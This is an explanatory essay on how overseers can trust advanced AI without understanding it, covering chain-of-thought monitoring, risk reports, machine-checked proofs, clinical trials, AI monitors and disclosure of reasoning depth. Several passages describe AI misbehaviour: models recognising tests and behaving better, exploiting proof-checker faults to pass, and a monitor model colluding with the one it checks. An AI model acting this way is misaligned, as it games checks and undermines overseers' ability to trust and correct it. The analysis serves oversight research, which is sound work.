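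A change that nobody can explain is harder to reverse. OpenAI measured Astra's control over its chain of thought and found that it increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. When it released Astra, the company was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that architecture changes were not responsible. The increase correlated with Astra's ability to do more without written reasoning, but that doesn't show which part of the training to change.

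Gurnee and colleagues based a method for correcting a model's behaviour on an explanation of how it reasons. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training what it would say should also change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and ablating these representations largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers know roughly what the improvement depends on, they know what to check if the method fails elsewhere.

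### Judging whether the overall risk is low

Companies have to combine this evidence to judge whether their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

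Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

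Overseers don't need to know much about a model's aims if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests it may not last long. With much greater access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

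To replace that reason, companies would need good evidence about what their models tend to do. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

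Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI lags behind its capabilities. A model's chain of thought can be the best evidence overseers have, as it was in OpenAI's tests and for the Hugging Face investigators. Korbak, Pachocki and their co-authors called it fragile in 2025, which is a good reason not to base a whole safety case on it, but doesn't mean that overseers lose little without it. After Astra's release, Korbak told followers that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", Gizmodo reports.

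Pachocki expects models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor, according to Mills. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a limit it has not defined, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

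## What can overseers rely on when understanding is missing?

Overseers who can't read or explain a model can still check what it produces, measure how well it works, have another AI system examine it, or limit the designs that developers may use. It is normal to trust something on grounds other than understanding, as people do with medicines and machines they can't explain. But each of these methods works only under certain conditions, which advanced models don't always meet.

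### Checking the product

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026). The model also produced a proof in Lean, which a computer can check in four steps.

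1. Someone writes the theorem's statement as code, using definitions from a library.
2. The author, human or machine, writes a proof. Each step must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem.
3. A fairly small program called the kernel compares every step with fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.
4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on, so nobody can slip in an extra assumption as an axiom without it showing up.

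A formal proof that passes a computer's check is guaranteed to establish its statement even if nobody reads it, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains. An overseer therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or know anything about how the model works.

A machine-checked proof guarantees only the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem appears to be the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

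People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The theorem would be true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof, but that proof would prove nothing about Fermat's problem.

The Yang–Mills proof had a milder problem of this kind. Five physicists agreed to review it, and in early November they were focusing on whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the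 submission didn't properly credit the work it built on, which no proof checker would detect.

Checking a statement can be a big job. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. A proof of the classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of definitions that matter to its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a system managed to prove it, which is reasonable because a wrong entry in a complete list of groups would probably make the theorem false. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

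The kernel can have faults too. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting any theorem, even a false one. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't share that fault but had another, and one false proof could exploit both faults. In a later case, both checkers accepted the same false proof, according to Lean's notes. This matters more when a model writes the proof, because training that rewards it for passing the checker would also reward it for exploiting a fault. Using several checkers makes such exploits harder but doesn't rule them out.

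### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how people rebuilt the proof on their own computers and ran several checkers on it. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Within about a day, the organisations behind Lean and its library had certified the result. Alpöge had said that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

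Experts had written the formal statement years earlier, which made it easier to trust, but an early version risked being false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. The function in the hypothesis has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false. Mathematicians showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

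People could therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. To know that it is true, they need to know that every step of the proof is valid, but to understand why, they also need to see which ideas make the proof work and where else those ideas apply. Fukui calls this gap an "understanding debt". Within days, a rewrite had cut the proof to 112,827 lines, and a 265-page guide had reduced its central inequality to 13 assumptions that it did not prove. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI similarly describes its models' manuscripts as raw data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

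STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started testing whether authors understand the papers they submit. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author can appear on at most five. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

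STOC also requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears and explains the main ideas and difficulties. AI can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, slightly more than the organisers' upper estimate of 1,600. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but a well-rehearsed author could still give a good talk about a paper they don't understand well. The rules are an experiment, and they test a person's understanding of the result, not of the model that found it.

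A proof checker is useful to overseers wherever they can state exactly what they want. For example, they could require a model to prove that a program never deletes a file outside one folder, and then run the program without knowing how the model wrote it. Park proposes that AI systems put the claims behind important decisions into a form that machines can check, but accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly chosen question. One team completed a formal version of OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture only by assuming its two deepest ingredients without proof. Most instructions people give a chatbot, such as "be honest" or "give this patient good advice", have no formal statement.

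### Measured outcomes

Medicine usually can't prove that a treatment works, so it relies on trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine should evaluate AI the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. London adds that theories about how a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than a careful measurement.

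A trial published in 1991 shows how badly a good explanation can mislead. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a sign of danger. Certain drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Gommers and colleagues applied this kind of test to AI in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, and published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every set of x-rays. In the other, AI software scored each set and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most sets and two read those with the highest scores.

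| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Using AI did not increase false alarms, and earlier results had shown that it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These results are strong evidence for using the software in similar clinics, and getting them did not require anyone to explain how it recognises cancer.

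It is weaker evidence that the software saves lives. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell by 12%, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If 93 cancers had appeared between screenings in both groups, the share with AI would still have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever make the women ill, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

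Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes a different view from London. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that people should build models they can understand from the start. An explanation added afterwards can't match the original model perfectly, because then it would be the same model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in about 10% of cases, and people can't tell which ones.

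Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. Some American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. In one of her examples, a model with three rules, based only on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted this about as accurately as COMPAS.

A case from pneumonia care illustrates where Rudin and London disagree. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. That was true in the records, because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, which supports Rudin. London could reply that a trial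 of decisions made with the model, rather than a test on old records, would also have revealed the problem, though possibly after patients had been harmed.

Rudin's argument is most convincing for data that fits in a table, with columns such as age and blood pressure. It is much less useful for choosing a chatbot, because nobody has shown that a model simple enough to read in full can do the same work. Overseers mostly have to choose between measuring the outcomes of using chatbots and not using chatbots at all.

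### When a trial says less

A trial supports conclusions about what it tested. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but developers often replace and retrain AI models. The women in the Swedish trial were screened in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in 2026. In that time, a company may replace its chatbot several times. Small changes can also matter. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of flawed code made it broadly misaligned.

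Conditions also have to stay similar to those in the trial. Screening software does one narrow task, and a clinic can check whether its machines and patients resemble the trial's. Even then, image models can pick up on differences in how hospitals take x-rays. People ask general-purpose models to do things that no trial included, and there is no obvious way to draw a representative sample of their requests.

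Trials are also poor at detecting rare, serious failures. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without one, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. An overseer who understood the cause of a failure might be able to rule it out with much less data.

Unlike screening software, an advanced language model can sometimes detect that it is in a trial, and may behave better as a result. Overseers can reduce this problem by measuring outcomes in real use, where there is no artificial scenario to recognise. But any failure then harms real people, so this method suits small, reversible errors much better than catastrophic ones.

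### AI systems that check other AI systems

A model can read far more of another model's activity than people can. It can label neurons, summarise reasoning and search for misbehaviour. The easier its reports are to check, the less overseers have to trust it. If it points to a line of code that leaks passwords, a programmer can look at the line. A mistake in a guide that AI agents write to part of the Riemann proof can mislead readers, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

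It is much harder to check a report that nothing is wrong. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents, the first pass set aside all but 9.2 million. If people had read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million, chosen at random, and found nothing, the same 3/*n* rule would have shown that fewer than about one in a thousand contained an incident. That could still mean as many as 472,000 transcripts with incidents. The whole search found only four incidents, so random checks would almost certainly have missed any that the filter had missed.

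Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of misbehaviour. Both will miss only 1% of it if their mistakes are unrelated, but more than 5% if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot. Shared blind spots are likely because language models learn from similar text and developers often train one on another's outputs. Even the proof checkers Lean and nanoda accepted the same false proof, though different people wrote them to follow exact rules.

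A checker might also help the model it is supposed to check. *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2023) studies this problem by treating a capable model as if it were trying to sneak harmful code past its overseers. Overseers can use a weaker model as the monitor because it is less likely to be capable of plotting, but it may also miss a clever attack. A second copy of the capable model would understand the code better but might cooperate with the first. Overseers can test for this cooperation by planting harmful code of their own and seeing whether the monitor reports it.

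Planted examples measure how well a checker finds the problems people thought to plant, as long as it can't tell them from real ones. They are still the best way to avoid an endless chain of checkers. At some point, people need a result they can verify themselves, such as a proof, a planted error or a specific piece of evidence. STOC's organisers apply the same principle when they let reviewers use AI to support their judgement but not to replace it.

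### Disclosure and limits on design

Outsiders can't judge any of this evidence properly if they don't know what kind of system they are dealing with. Redwood Research therefore wants AI companies to report opaque serial depth, which measures how long a calculation can run inside a model without passing through readable text. It considers the most important figure to be the largest depth a company uses in practice. The usual range would also be useful, as would the greatest depth at which the model could easily run and still work well. Without that last figure, a company could report a low depth for a model it could make much deeper by changing a setting.

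Because a company can calculate depth before training, a regulator or auditor could object before the company pays for the training run. The model also can't improve its score by behaving well in a test. However, someone independent would have to check the company's figures, since outsiders can't work out the depth of a private model from its answers.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses other problems besides garbled reasoning. A shallow model might learn hidden ways of reasoning from a deeper model's outputs, so they suggest that companies disclose this kind of training. The measure can also produce false alarms. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to a flaw in the definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations as depth.

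Regulators or companies could go further and limit depth. Suppose they set the limit at 34,000, about twice the depth of the deepest open models that Redwood Research examined. By Redwood's rough formula, an ordinary transformer with a width of 16,384 and about a million tokens of text could have about 365 layers and still comply. A 100-layer model with a depth of 8,600 per pass would exceed the limit after four steps of continuous latent reasoning. For now, such a limit would barely restrict developers of ordinary transformers, and it would rule out the designs that worry Redwood Research most.

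If hidden reasoning turned out to work much better than readable reasoning, developers who kept reasoning readable would have to give up that improvement or pay for longer chains of thought to get the same result. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2024, when they trained models at OpenAI to write solutions to school mathematics problems. Training for correct answers alone made the solutions harder for people to check. Training the model to convince a smaller checking model made the solutions easier to check, but the model got fewer problems right.

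Still, legible reasoning makes the other substitutes for understanding work better. It gives monitors more evidence and helps people find out why a trial went wrong. A company could lose customers if it kept its models legible and its competitors did not, which is a good argument for a common rule. But a limit on depth wouldn't be enough, because a model can also write down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does.

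### An AI that orders medicines

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI agent to read patients' records and order their medicines, placing about a million orders a year. The hospitals first run a trial of 20,000 orders, in which doctors review every order before the patient receives anything. The doctors find no serious errors.

| Safeguard | What the hospitals would learn | What could still go wrong |
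|---|---|---|
| Proof that the ordering software enforces written safety rules | No order can exceed a listed dose or include a recorded allergy | The rules are incomplete, or the record is wrong |
| Trial of 20,000 orders | The serious error rate is probably below 0.015% under similar conditions | The model, the patients or the way staff use it changes |
| Second AI that reviews each order | Which orders look suspicious, and why | Both models miss the same mistake |
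| Disclosure of depth and model changes | How much hidden reasoning the design allows, and when to repeat tests | A shallow, unchanged model still makes bad decisions |

The proof gives the strongest guarantee but covers the fewest kinds of error. It rules out a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. The trial covers every kind of serious error but can't rule out up to 150 a year. If the second AI caught 90% of these and its misses were unrelated to the first model's mistakes, up to 15 a year would reach patients. The number could be much higher if the two models tended to miss the same errors.

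The hospitals should rely mainly on the trial, because it comes closest to measuring what they care about. They could add the safety rules cheaply and use the second AI to catch some of the remaining problems. Disclosure is the least useful evidence about patient safety when they first switch the system on. It becomes important when the supplier replaces the model six months later, because without it the hospitals might not know that their trial had tested a different system.
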